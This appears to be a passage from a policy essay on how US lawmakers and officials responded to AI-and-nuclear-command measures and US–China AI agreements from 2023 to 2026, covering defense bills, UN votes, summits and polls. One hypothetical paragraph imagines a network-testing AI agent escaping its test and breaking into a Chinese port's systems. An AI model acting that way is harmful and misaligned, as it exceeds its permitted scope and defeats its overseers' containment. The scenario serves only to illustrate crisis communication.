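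The same act shows how Congress binds a president on nuclear weapons when it wants to. Every year since fiscal 2017, members had prohibited the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 long-range land-based missiles. In the 2026 act, they moved this rule into the federal code, where it stays in force until a later Congress changes it. They also prohibited the Air Force from keeping fewer than its current 450 launch facilities, 50 of which are spares.

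Section 1638 looks weak beside the missile rule, which contains a number that anyone can check and which bases and jobs in several states depend on. A rule against launch by machine doesn't protect any bases, and it restricts something the Pentagon says it has no intention of doing, so members have little reason to fight for stronger wording.

### The ban in the 2027 bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its version of the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would categorically prohibit using autonomous systems and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The article traces this idea to the bill that Markey, Lieu, Beyer and Buck introduced three years earlier.

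The ban came from Democrats. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the committee's senior Democrat, and Chris Coons of Delaware had introduced most of its text as a separate bill on 8 June. Their bill incorporated much of another by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits Kelly with the provision that humans keep authority over lethal force.

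The committee's Republican majority accepted the Reed and Coons text into the basic draft of the bill. This is better evidence of bipartisan support than anything that happened in 2023 or 2024, because Republicans could have left the text out. The text was also an actual prohibition, written by Democrats while a Republican was president.

But the nuclear ban was a small part of the package Republicans were accepting. The framework mainly concerns conventional weapons. It would require that people can supervise and stop autonomous systems, and it would set up a record of failures and near misses. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the Arms Control Association describes it as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons. A Republican who wanted many more such weapons could support it comfortably. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the bill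 mentioned only "prohibited uses" and did not say that one of them was launching nuclear weapons.

The whole bill then ran into disputes unrelated to AI and nuclear launch. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the committee approved it by 18 votes to 9. On 14 July the full Senate voted 50 to 46 to open debate on it, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 on 22 July, after deciding to attach an unrelated bill on voter eligibility.

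In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House's bill with the committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* because they had no version from the full Senate. A week later, the Center for American Progress urged members to put strong limits in the final act in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Congress had not finished the act by early December. A late finish is normal for these acts, and the ban could still become law or be dropped in the final negotiations.

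### How far a ban should go

A ban limited to the launch decision is unlikely to trouble the military. General Anthony Cotton, who led Strategic Command, had already said the command would use AI to help people decide faster while keeping a human in the loop. Section 1638 allowed that, and so does the Senate committee's ban. Officers have much more reason to object to limits on using AI in the work that comes before the decision.

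Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed such limits on 2 June 2026. Her *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to select targets for nuclear weapons or to carry out a launch. It has no exception for target selection under meaningful human control, which Markey's bill had allowed.

Nuclear planners have good reason to use computers, because they must match many weapons to many targets while allowing for flight times, defenses and the chance that some weapons will fail. The bill takes its definition of AI from an existing law, and that definition covers systems that make recommendations as well as decisions. A program that suggests which missile to aim at which silo might therefore be illegal, even if officers checked every line of its output. Strategic Command could reasonably argue that this would slow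 planning without making the plans safer.

The case for a broad ban is that a president in a crisis can choose only among the options planners have prepared. If software has shaped all of them, human control over the choice may mean little. A rule that let AI propose targets but required officers to understand and approve each one might satisfy both sides. Another section of Gillibrand's bill comes close to this, saying that AI may support recommendations but may not replace accountable human judgment. The two passages are hard to reconcile.

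The bill is also confusingly drafted. It bans the use of AI for nuclear targeting and launch outright, yet it lists those uses among the "high-consequence" applications that a very senior official must approve before the military deploys them.

The approval rules could still be valuable for other nuclear systems, because the bill's definition of a high-consequence application refers to any use in nuclear command, control and communications. If the Pentagon applied the rules to warning software, it would have to test the software realistically, write down how it can fail, and give trained operators a way to override it. The Pentagon would also normally have to notify Congress at least 15 days before deploying the software. These requirements would guard against a false alarm better than any of the bans on machine launch.

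The committee left the ban on AI targeting out of its bill. Whether or not Strategic Command asked for this, the result suited it.

### What a law can do that a statement cannot

The American proposals and the Lima statement all keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, but they differ a good deal in what they cover and how binding they are.

| Measure | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch Act, 2023 | Launching or choosing targets without meaningful human control | Spending ban; never became law |
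| Lima statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Non-binding affirmation by two leaders |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | Weapon functions, checks on orders, human action in carrying them out | Statement of policy; law |
| Gillibrand's bill, June 2026 | Using AI to choose nuclear targets or carry out a launch | Ban; introduced only |
| Senate committee's bill, June 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate | Ban; not law by early December 2026 |

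The committee's ban is the closest to the Lima statement, since both concern the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi only affirmed the need for human control of that decision. If Congress enacts the ban, American officials will be legally required to maintain that control.

Section 1638 constrains a president more than the Lima statement does, but less than a statutory ban would. A president can abandon the Lima statement by saying so or by ignoring it, but would need both houses of Congress to repeal a ban. Section 1638 also remains law until Congress changes it, but its wording leaves a president a lot of freedom. An administration that disregarded it would mostly risk awkward questions from the committees that oversee its budget.

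The Lima statement does more than the American measures only because Xi took part in it. No American law can show that Beijing accepts the principle, or give American diplomats a Chinese statement to quote back to Beijing.

Congress did mention China often in these bills, but as an adversary. According to the Center for AI Policy, the 2025 act required a Pentagon council to identify AI models that would be dangerous in an adversary's hands and to find ways to keep adversaries from getting them. The Senate committee opened its summary of the 2027 bill by warning of an "axis of aggressors", with China named first. The section titles in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) refer to Chinese optical fiber, routers and televisions, and to entertainment projects with ties to the Chinese government. One section would require a yearly assessment of how much certain AI chips contribute to China's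 military power. The same concern with controlling technology lay behind the House's export-control bill of May 2024.

The bill also calls for a Pentagon strategy on crisis management in the South China Sea, so its drafters did not oppose reducing the risk of an accidental war with China, but they treated that as a task for American planners.

The record therefore supports the view that Congress backed the principle of human control but did not endorse the bargain with Beijing. Its support was mild in law, with one sentence of policy in 2024, and firmer in committee in 2026. Bad timing can explain why section 1638 does not mention the Lima statement, but it cannot explain the 2026 ban. Senators wrote that ban a year and a half after Lima, and the Arms Control Association traces it to Markey's bill.

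A senator may have brought up the Lima statement when the committee discussed the ban, but that discussion took place in closed session. The provision does not give the agreement with Xi as a reason for the ban.

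## Trump and Xi, 2025–2026: similar agreements under a Republican president

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and was not obliged to continue Biden's AI talks or repeat the Lima statement. Jake Sullivan had urged Trump's team to keep the talks going but found little interest. In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* described the planned meeting as the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump. By then the two governments had gone more than two years without a second round.

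The Lima statement did not depend on further meetings. Trump could have reaffirmed or disowned it, and his administration had an opportunity to do either at the United Nations in autumn 2025, when other countries proposed a resolution that cited it.

### A vote against a resolution that cited Lima

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Its preamble notes what China and the United States affirmed on 16 November 2024, quotes the words about human control, and urges other countries to make similar declarations. The resolution demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons no longer exist. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies saying that these systems will not on their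 own initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons.

The United States voted against the resolution. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, 118 countries voted in favor, 9 voted against, and 44 abstained. No country with nuclear weapons supported it. Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The American, British and French governments had explained their position on 31 October, after the vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee. Speaking for all three in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a French diplomat said the resolution did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The diplomat also repeated, almost word for word, the three governments' 2022 promise to keep humans involved in every action critical to informing and executing a decision on using nuclear weapons.

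The Trump administration had therefore kept the policy behind the Lima statement, in a version broader than anything Xi had accepted. But it presented the policy as a commitment shared with two allies and did not mention that Biden and Xi had affirmed part of it in Lima, although China's endorsement was the main thing Biden had gained there. In the same speech, the three governments criticized one nuclear state's "significant and opaque build-up", which plainly meant China's.

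The complaint about benefits has some basis in the text, although it seems odd to oppose a demand for something one already promises to do. The Assembly mentioned opportunities to use AI for disarmament, such as verification, but not for making nuclear command more reliable. It also asked for more than Biden and Xi had affirmed. It wanted human oversight of whole systems, including those that warn of an attack, and asked nuclear states to tell other governments, as far as security allowed, how they were ensuring this oversight.

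In their RSIS analysis, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani thought the nuclear states were guarding against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. This is plausible, because a government has less freedom to interpret its own promise once 118 others have demanded that it keep the promise and report on its progress.

The vote is weak evidence that Trump rejected Biden's approach, because Britain and France voted the same way for the same stated reason. A Democratic administration might well have cast the same vote.

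The American vote on a second resolution, on military AI in general, shows a clearer change. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) pointed out that the United States had supported a similar text in 2024. This time the United Nations recorded 167 votes in favor and 5 against, from the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Britain and France did not oppose it. Klare linked the American vote to Trump's talk of a race for "global dominance" in AI.

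The United States' *Explanation of vote* on that resolution said the administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It added that the administration welcomed engagement with other countries on AI outside the UN, which left room for an agreement with Xi.

Their colleagues sounded less interested in such agreements when they discussed nuclear weapons. According to the United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) on the nuclear resolutions, the obstacle to disarmament was that China and Russia had not engaged in meaningful arms control, not "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements". The Lima statement was the kind of diplomatic text these officials were dismissing, and Sullivan had been careful to explain that it was not arms control.

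The two governments also moved closer together on international rules for military AI, mainly because the United States backed away from such rules. In 2024 China stayed out of the Seoul statement on military AI, which the United States endorsed. In 2025 China abstained on the nuclear resolution while the United States voted no, although Mennesson and Harjani describe China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear states. Neither country joined the final declaration at the next conference in the Seoul series, held in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

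### Beijing, May 2026

Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, two years after the Geneva talks. The Chinese government then announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI, but did not say when. In *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, written the following week for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi noted that the American government had issued no similar statement. They inferred from Trump's remarks on the flight home that the leaders had discussed little about AI beyond working together on shared safety standards.

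At Woodside, the White House had stressed the risks of AI, while the Chinese readout had mentioned only talks. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute pointed to Mythos to explain Beijing's new interest. The American company Anthropic had released this model, which had formidable hacking abilities, only to a limited group.

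According to Lee, Chinese officials first suspected hype or an excuse to deny China access. They then began to worry that American companies could build powerful cyberattack tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. Lee thought this gave Beijing a real reason to support a protocol on misuse and crisis communication. Sullivan had said that the dangers of advanced AI seemed abstract to Chinese officials in 2024, but the possibility of a model breaking into their own networks made those dangers much more concrete.

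Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, argued in the same forum that the response to the shock should include guardrails, crisis channels and cooperation on defense, not just more export controls. He thought both governments had already gone too far in using supply chains as weapons. He suggested that Washington consider letting China use such models for defensive purposes. Congress would have been very hard to persuade, since members had spent years trying to keep American AI out of China.

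Disagreement over chips had spoiled the Geneva talks, but chips came up unusually little in Beijing. Jamieson Greer, Trump's trade representative, said the two sides had not discussed chip export controls. Kenton Thibaut, one of four experts in the Atlantic Council's *What did Trump and Xi accomplish?* (2026), thought China put up with the existing limits partly because it did not expect the United States to tighten them suddenly.

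Trump had also already loosened the limits in December 2025, when he announced that the American company Nvidia could sell China its H200, an advanced AI chip though not its best. A critic looking for a concession, as Michael McCaul had done after Woodside, could have pointed to this decision, which was more closely related to AI than a police laboratory. But Trump made it five months before the summit, and the specialists' accounts don't link it to talks on AI safety. By the time Williams and Badgi wrote, reportedly no H200s had reached China because the Chinese authorities were restricting purchases, so allowing the sales would have been an odd way to persuade Beijing to negotiate.

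### Familiar complaints, different parties

Three days before the summit, Senator Sanders welcomed the news that Trump and Xi would discuss AI (*Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*). He had recently brought American and Chinese scientists together at the Capitol, and said they had warned that the world was "woefully unprepared". He wanted the two leaders to let scientists share technical information and agree on red lines for dangerous behavior by AI. He also called for safe and effective models, and for progress toward a treaty banning superintelligence, which he defined as an artificial mind smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control.

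Senator Sanders had thus plainly welcomed AI talks with China before a summit, which Markey had stopped short of doing on the day of the Woodside summit. Sanders was also praising a president he opposed on almost everything else, which makes his support more convincing than a party colleague's would have been. However, he endorsed the idea of talks before anyone knew what they would produce, and he wanted them to lead to far more than either government had proposed.

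Most other members had different concerns. *Trump's China trip highlights bipartisan shift in Washington's approach to Beijing*, a South China Morning Post story published in The Star, describes leading Democrats attacking Trump much as Republicans had attacked Biden. Chuck Schumer said before the trip that the president "must not sell America out to China". He, Jeanne Shaheen and Elizabeth Warren warned against trading security commitments for economic deals.

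After the summit, Shaheen and the other Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee said they were "deeply disturbed" by Trump's refusal to defend American support for Taiwan. They accused him of being willing to sacrifice national security for "minimal and reversible deals". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, objected to using arms sales to Taiwan as a bargaining chip.

Republicans were more supportive but attached conditions. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee, said the United States should engage China "from a position of strength" and keep supporting Taiwan. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas warned against letting economic talks weaken the American military position in Asia or reduce scrutiny of China's technological ambitions. The newspaper found that few members of either party opposed the meeting itself.

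None of the politicians in that story discusses the AI dialogue, but they may still have had views on it. The committee Democrats' statement was long, so the story may have left out any mention of the dialogue. The reporter was also writing about attitudes to China in general, and Taiwan was the obvious subject. Beijing had announced the dialogue with hardly any detail, so there was little to praise or attack.

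Trump was also accused, as Biden had been, of being too eager for a meeting. In 2023 Nikki Haley said that Biden had "begged" to see Xi. In 2026 Melanie Hart of the Atlantic Council, a former State Department adviser on China, wrote that Trump had "portrayed the United States as desperately needing Beijing's favor". She thought that bringing so many business leaders, and announcing deals that Beijing would not confirm, had encouraged Chinese officials to bargain hard.

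Matthew Kroenig, Hart's colleague at the Council, was glad that the summit had produced no breakthrough. The only breakthroughs he could imagine were impossible, such as persuading China to change its economic system, or undesirable, such as weakening American policy on Taiwan. He thought a lack of results could mean that the president had given nothing important away. McCaul had held Biden to a harsher standard, treating a meeting without results as a failure that made the country look weak.

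The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was similarly calm. Its *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) counted few major new deals and expected future engagement to focus on "managing tensions, testing commitments, and limiting risks". Biden's officials could have used those words to defend the Geneva talks. This outlook is also quite different from that of Mike Gallagher and Matt Pottinger, who had argued two years earlier that the United States should try to win the competition with China rather than manage it.

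None of the four experts who assessed the 2026 Beijing summit for the Atlantic Council discussed AI safety talks. Two of the nine who assessed the 2023 Woodside summit for the Council had mentioned them, both favorably. The comparison is slightly unfair because the Council published its 2026 assessment on the day the summit ended.

### Washington, September 2026

By the time Xi came to Washington on 24 September, the dangers of AI had become front-page news in the United States. Earlier that month, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that they were slowing AI development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A researcher had also resigned from Anthropic in protest at what he considered reckless risks.

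Xi sounded more worried about AI than Trump did. He said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that AI was "always under human control". Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took to mean that he still opposed new restrictions. Trump had told reporters that month that "whoever wins with AI wins". Biden had pressed China to take AI risk seriously, but Trump left much of the talk of risk to Xi.

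Even so, Trump and Xi agreed on more than Biden and Xi had at Woodside. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), they decided to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries. The White House described a dialogue channel on the risks and benefits of AI, with a follow-up exchange in November.

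These descriptions suggest slightly different things. A dialogue on risks and benefits could be another Geneva, with delegations reading out their concerns. A channel for incidents has a much clearer purpose. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that finds weaknesses in computer networks. The agent escapes the test and breaks into a Chinese port's systems, and the cranes stop. Officials in Beijing can see that the intrusion came from the United States and have a few hours to decide whether it was sabotage. With a working channel, they could ask someone in Washington, who could find the company and tell them what the agent had done and whether it had stopped.

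They might not believe the answer. The American and Chinese experts in the unofficial talks had the same problem in their exercise about the pilot killed by a faulty algorithm. A channel would work better if officials had already used it for small incidents and found each other's reports true. The channel that opened in Geneva had lasted only a day, which was too short to build that record.

CBS News judged that the summit had produced no major breakthrough, but reported that analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had also declared how much AI mattered to them in global competition. "That makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together," Kreps said.

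The press had become much more interested in the subject. In 2023, the ABC News analysis of Woodside mentioned pandas but not the AI talks. In 2026, the same network devoted an article to whether the summit had made the world safer from AI. Its reporter linked the subject to growing public concern about catastrophic risks. By then, company heads were making alarming statements to journalists, and an agreement on AI no longer needed much explanation.

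One minor result, according to the White House, was an agreement to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The name could cause confusion because specialists use "superintelligence" for AI that would far surpass human abilities, which Sanders had asked Trump in May to negotiate a ban on. A future agreement to restrict "super intelligence" could now apply to all AI or only to the kind Sanders wanted banned.

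### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the annual Asia-Pacific summit that had also brought Biden and Xi together in Woodside and Lima. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and called this one of the trip's main achievements.

The agreement appears to go further than Lima because it covers more than nuclear weapons. But *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne, quotes Bessent describing the agreement in at least three ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). In the same sentence he said that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later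 he said that no major military operation should be launched "without a human being involved".

The differences would matter a great deal in a war. Suppose an admiral orders an attack on an enemy fleet and sends two hundred drones that choose their targets without human approval. This fits the last version, because a human launched the operation. It may violate the first, because each choice of target is arguably a military decision and no human took part in it. Under the second, the answer depends on whether sinking one ship counts as a major action of its own.

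"Involved" is also weaker than the "human control" that Biden and Xi affirmed over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Control suggests that a person can say no. An officer who watches a screen while a machine carries out its plan is involved, but may control very little. A nuclear launch is a major military action, so the Shenzhen agreement, as Bessent described it, covers nuclear weapons too, but it requires only that humans be involved.

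Despite these ambiguities, Bessent was describing something Biden had never obtained. Biden and Xi never agreed to the ban on AI in autonomous weapons that the South China Morning Post had predicted before Woodside. On military AI more generally, Biden got only Xi's agreement in Lima to develop it prudently and responsibly. Requiring human involvement in major operations is much less than a ban, but it is more specific than the Lima agreement.

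There is much less published evidence for the agreement than for the one in Lima. In 2024 both governments included the sentence on nuclear weapons in their readouts, in nearly the same words, and the national security adviser answered questions about it the same day. The Reuters report on Shenzhen relies on Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who has no responsibility for military operations.

Xi's public remarks offer only partial support. In Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language report from China's state news agency, Xi said that the two countries should step up their contacts, prevent risks from AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The report attributes this remark to Xi alone, whereas the Chinese readout from Lima described what both presidents had stressed. The remark also does not mention weapons or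 military decisions, and Xi had said almost the same thing about human control in Washington two months earlier, so it is poor evidence of a new military agreement.

Bessent may still have been right. He had just come back from the meeting, and a false claim would have been risky because Beijing could have denied it. Xinhua's English account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". A written rule on military AI would fit into such a plan. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

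However, the agreement is less useful than Lima's until both governments publish a common text. American diplomats can quote the 2024 sentence to Beijing from the Chinese government's own website, and the General Assembly has quoted it too. If a Chinese commander gave a machine control of an attack, Washington's only source for the new agreement would be an American official's television interview.

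Bessent said that keeping a human involved had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies needed to stay ahead because that was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. On Monday of the same week, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Biden had similarly announced steep tariffs on Chinese goods on the day of the Geneva talks in May 2024. In both cases, the president could cite a new restriction if accused of going soft on China.

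Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described hand-holding and a brief hug between the two leaders, and noted that large disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. Other outlets covered the military agreement separately. Military Times, written for American service members, ran the Reuters report by Lawder and Chiacu (2026) under the same headline as AsiaOne. The technology site TechRadar was more skeptical, adding in its headline for *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

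In Lima, too, neither government said what human control required. But a nuclear launch is a single, rare decision that most people can picture, and in the United States only the president can make it. Armed forces make thousands of other decisions every day, so a rule covering those decisions needs definitions much more urgently.

### Who changed position, and who remembered Biden

Sanders was consistent under both presidents. He cosponsored Markey's bill to keep machines from launching nuclear weapons in 2023, under Biden, whom he usually supported, and welcomed Trump's talks three years later even though he did not usually support Trump. Warren had also cosponsored the bill. Her 2026 warning about trading away security commitments doesn't contradict that, because one can want humans to control nuclear weapons and still distrust a trade deal with Xi.

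Schumer, who had led a bipartisan delegation to China in October 2023, warned Trump in May 2026 not to sell out the United States. He objected to what Trump might concede, not to Trump's trip, so he had not turned against engagement. But he sounded more like the Republicans who had attacked Woodside than like a senator who had visited Beijing himself.

Moolenaar, a Republican, had introduced a bill to end China's normal trade status in the week of the Lima meeting. Before the Beijing summit, he accepted engagement as long as it came from a position of strength. That condition was milder than the one set by the Select Committee's Republicans under Gallagher, who had wanted Beijing to act before talks went any further. It was also easier to meet, since any president can say he is negotiating from strength.

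The president's party probably explains part of the difference. But the reactions came from two different people, Gallagher and Moolenaar, and Moolenaar's statement in May concerned a summit on trade and Taiwan. It does not directly show whether he would have objected to the same AI dialogue under Biden.

J.D. Vance's case is similar. As a senator, he signed the December 2023 letter that criticized Biden for rewarding China before it had acted on fentanyl. He became Trump's vice president in January 2025. In Shenzhen, according to Xinhua, Trump cited results from cooperation with China on fentanyl. A vice president has little freedom to criticize his own administration's diplomacy, so it is hard to know whether Vance had changed his mind.

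Few of the people who discussed Trump's agreements mentioned that Biden had made similar ones. Sanders cited Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who negotiated on nuclear arms at the end of the Cold War, as a precedent. That was sensible if he hoped to persuade Trump, and Reagan's treaties were far more substantial than anything Biden and Xi agreed on. Bessent did not mention the 2024 Lima statement, the obvious comparison, in the remarks Reuters quoted. Williams and Badgi did not mention the Geneva talks in their analysis of the Beijing summit, and neither did Lee or Triolo.

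Mennesson and Harjani did mention the Lima statement as background to the UN resolution. The Geneva talks came up mainly as an example of what to avoid, when former participants and advocates of a new round explained why the first round had gone badly.

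## Why the steps drew so little support or opposition

Bernie Sanders was unusual in welcoming AI talks with China. Most politicians who commented on Biden's or Trump's summits with Xi did not mention AI. At least seven explanations for this are plausible, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The content was uncontroversial | Nobody attacks it, and people support it when asked |
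| Few people noticed | Reactions grow as coverage grows |
| Fentanyl, Taiwan and trade crowded AI out | Reactions appear when AI is the only subject |
| Biden was leaving office | Lima draws less response than Woodside or Geneva |
| Distrust of Beijing made any promise seem worthless | Critics warn that China will cheat, especially when Americans think worst of it |
| No vote forced members to take a position | Members take positions only where they have to vote |
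| People judged by the president's party | The parties swap sides when Trump replaces Biden |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, but some account for only the lack of support or only the lack of opposition. A harmless agreement gives critics nothing to attack, which doesn't explain why Biden's own party didn't boast about it. Distrust of Beijing could explain the missing praise, but it should have produced more criticism than it did.

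### What pollsters asked

No published poll of Americans appears to have covered the Woodside agreement, the Geneva talks or the Lima statement, so there is no measure of opinion before and after any of them, and no way to tell whether they affected Biden's approval rating. A few polls did cover the underlying choice between racing ahead on AI and accepting limits on it.

The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for "a more cautious path" in AI, interviewed 1,040 Americans in late June 2024, six weeks after the Geneva talks. TIME reported that 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be first. The wording favored caution because it defined the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose.

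In the same poll, 50 percent wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and testing that would stop any country from building a powerful AI system. Only 23 percent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. But 63 percent thought it should be illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries such as China.

These respondents were cautious about both AI and China, and Biden's combination of safety talks and export controls matched that caution. But none of the reported questions offered talks with Beijing as an option. Someone who wants to keep American AI out of China might see talks as either a sensible precaution or a waste of time.

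The University of Maryland's survey came closer to the subject of the Lima statement. *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the university's Program for Public Consultation, reports the answers of 3,610 registered voters in February 2024, between the Woodside summit and the Geneva talks. Eighty-one percent wanted the United States to work for a treaty prohibiting weapons that use AI to fire on targets without human control, and for an international agency to enforce it. Support was 77 percent among Republicans and 85 percent among Democrats.

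The Program for Public Consultation (2024) calls its method a "policymaking simulation". Respondents read a briefing and strongly stated arguments before they answered, so the result reflects what voters think after some study rather than their unprompted opinions. A binding treaty with an enforcement agency goes far beyond what Biden and Xi agreed on. Voters who favored such a treaty would probably have accepted the Lima statement, unless a promise from Xi put them off. The question was about a general treaty and did not single out China.

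### An easy principle that few people noticed

These polls and the record in Congress fit the view that the content was uncontroversial. No politician is on record arguing that a machine should be allowed to launch nuclear weapons, and the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted a ban on this in 2026.

Voters' agreement was less firm than it looks, though. In summer 2025, the Maryland program asked 1,202 adults the same question again. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 74 percent still favored the treaty, but between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against it convincing. One was that limits on the United States and its allies could give enemies the upper hand. An opponent of the Lima statement could have made the same argument,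 but had little reason to, since the statement didn't limit anything the Pentagon wanted to do.

Politicians also normally take up popular causes. In the 2024 survey, 86 percent of respondents wanted to prohibit distributing pornographic deepfakes made without the subject's consent, and members of Congress had already introduced two bills on the issue. Human control of weapons was nearly as popular. If the Lima statement had been useful to Democrats, at least a few would probably have claimed credit for it. Its content can therefore explain the lack of opposition but not the lack of support.

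Voters may not have heard of the Lima statement. Even major arms treaties attract little attention. In December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, a Pew survey found that a majority of Americans supported it. But Kreps, Saunders and Schultz point out that 52 percent had heard only a little about it and 31 percent had heard nothing. New START was a formal treaty that the Obama administration had negotiated and defended in public. The Lima statement was one sentence in a readout, and was probably no better known.

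Ignorance is a weaker explanation for why politicians said so little. Michael McCaul and Mike Gallagher issued statements on the day of the Woodside summit but chose other subjects, even though their staffs could read Biden's list of results, where AI was the third item.

More coverage did not bring much more comment. By September 2026, AI was important enough that Roll Call's *Amid surreal scenes, Trump flashes force and ‘friendship’ with China’s Xi* (2026) put Xi's remark about keeping it "under human control" in the line below the headline. Roll Call covers Congress, so members could hardly have missed the subject. Some of them may have commented on AI where national reporters did not cover it, but the best-known responses to Trump's diplomacy that year were still about Taiwan and trade.

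Even technology writers may have forgotten the 2024 Lima statement. In its summary line for Udinmwen's story on the Shenzhen agreement, TechRadar joked that China and the United States "finally agree on something", although they had agreed on something very similar two years earlier.

### Crowded out by other subjects

At every summit, politicians could also talk about subjects that made better targets for criticism than AI, such as fentanyl, detained Americans and arms for Taiwan. A politician with only a minute on television would reasonably choose one of those subjects over AI.

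The Geneva talks in May 2024 offer a rough test of this explanation because they covered only AI, with no fentanyl agreement or dispute over Taiwan to draw attention away from it. If other issues had been keeping people from voicing strong views about AI talks, some of those views should have appeared then. But the main American news stories on the meeting did not quote any member of Congress on whether it was a good idea.

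The test is imperfect because a one-day meeting of officials in Switzerland attracts far fewer reporters than a summit, so a member of Congress with a strong opinion might not have been asked for it. Still, members who care about an issue usually find a way to say so, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced its bill on AI exports that same month. Competition from other subjects probably reduced the response further, but AI talks drew little response even without it.

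### A president on his way out

Biden's departure can explain only the response to Lima. He was running for reelection both when he met Xi at Woodside and during the Geneva talks, so criticism of either step could have hurt him and praise could have helped. If his departure had been the main cause of the silence, those two steps should have drawn more comment than Lima, but all three drew hardly any comment on AI.

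The timing did affect what happened after Lima, because Biden had only two months left in office. A president with four more years could have repeated the statement in speeches, sent officials to build on it and asked allies in Congress to defend it. Nover, who was unusually enthusiastic about the statement, added that it was unclear how policy toward China would change under Trump. Democrats in Congress had little reason to spend Biden's last two months promoting an agreement that the next president might ignore.

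### Distrust of Beijing

Americans viewed China very negatively during Biden's last year. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research institute, asks people to rate countries from 0 to 100, where 0 is very negative. In August 2024, between the Geneva talks and the Lima statement, they gave China an average of 26, the lowest the Council had ever recorded. Republicans gave it 20 and Democrats 29 (Kafura 2026, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*).

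Distrust of Beijing does not seem to have driven the response. If it had, warnings that Beijing would cheat should have been common after Lima, but the clearest ones came a year earlier, from unnamed critics whom The Washington Times mentioned after Woodside. The Lima statement also gave little reason for such warnings, since neither side had much to gain by cheating.

Distrust is more convincing as a reason for the lack of praise. Even Democrats rated China at 29, so a Democratic senator who celebrated an understanding with Xi would have pleased few voters and given a future opponent a quotation to use against them.

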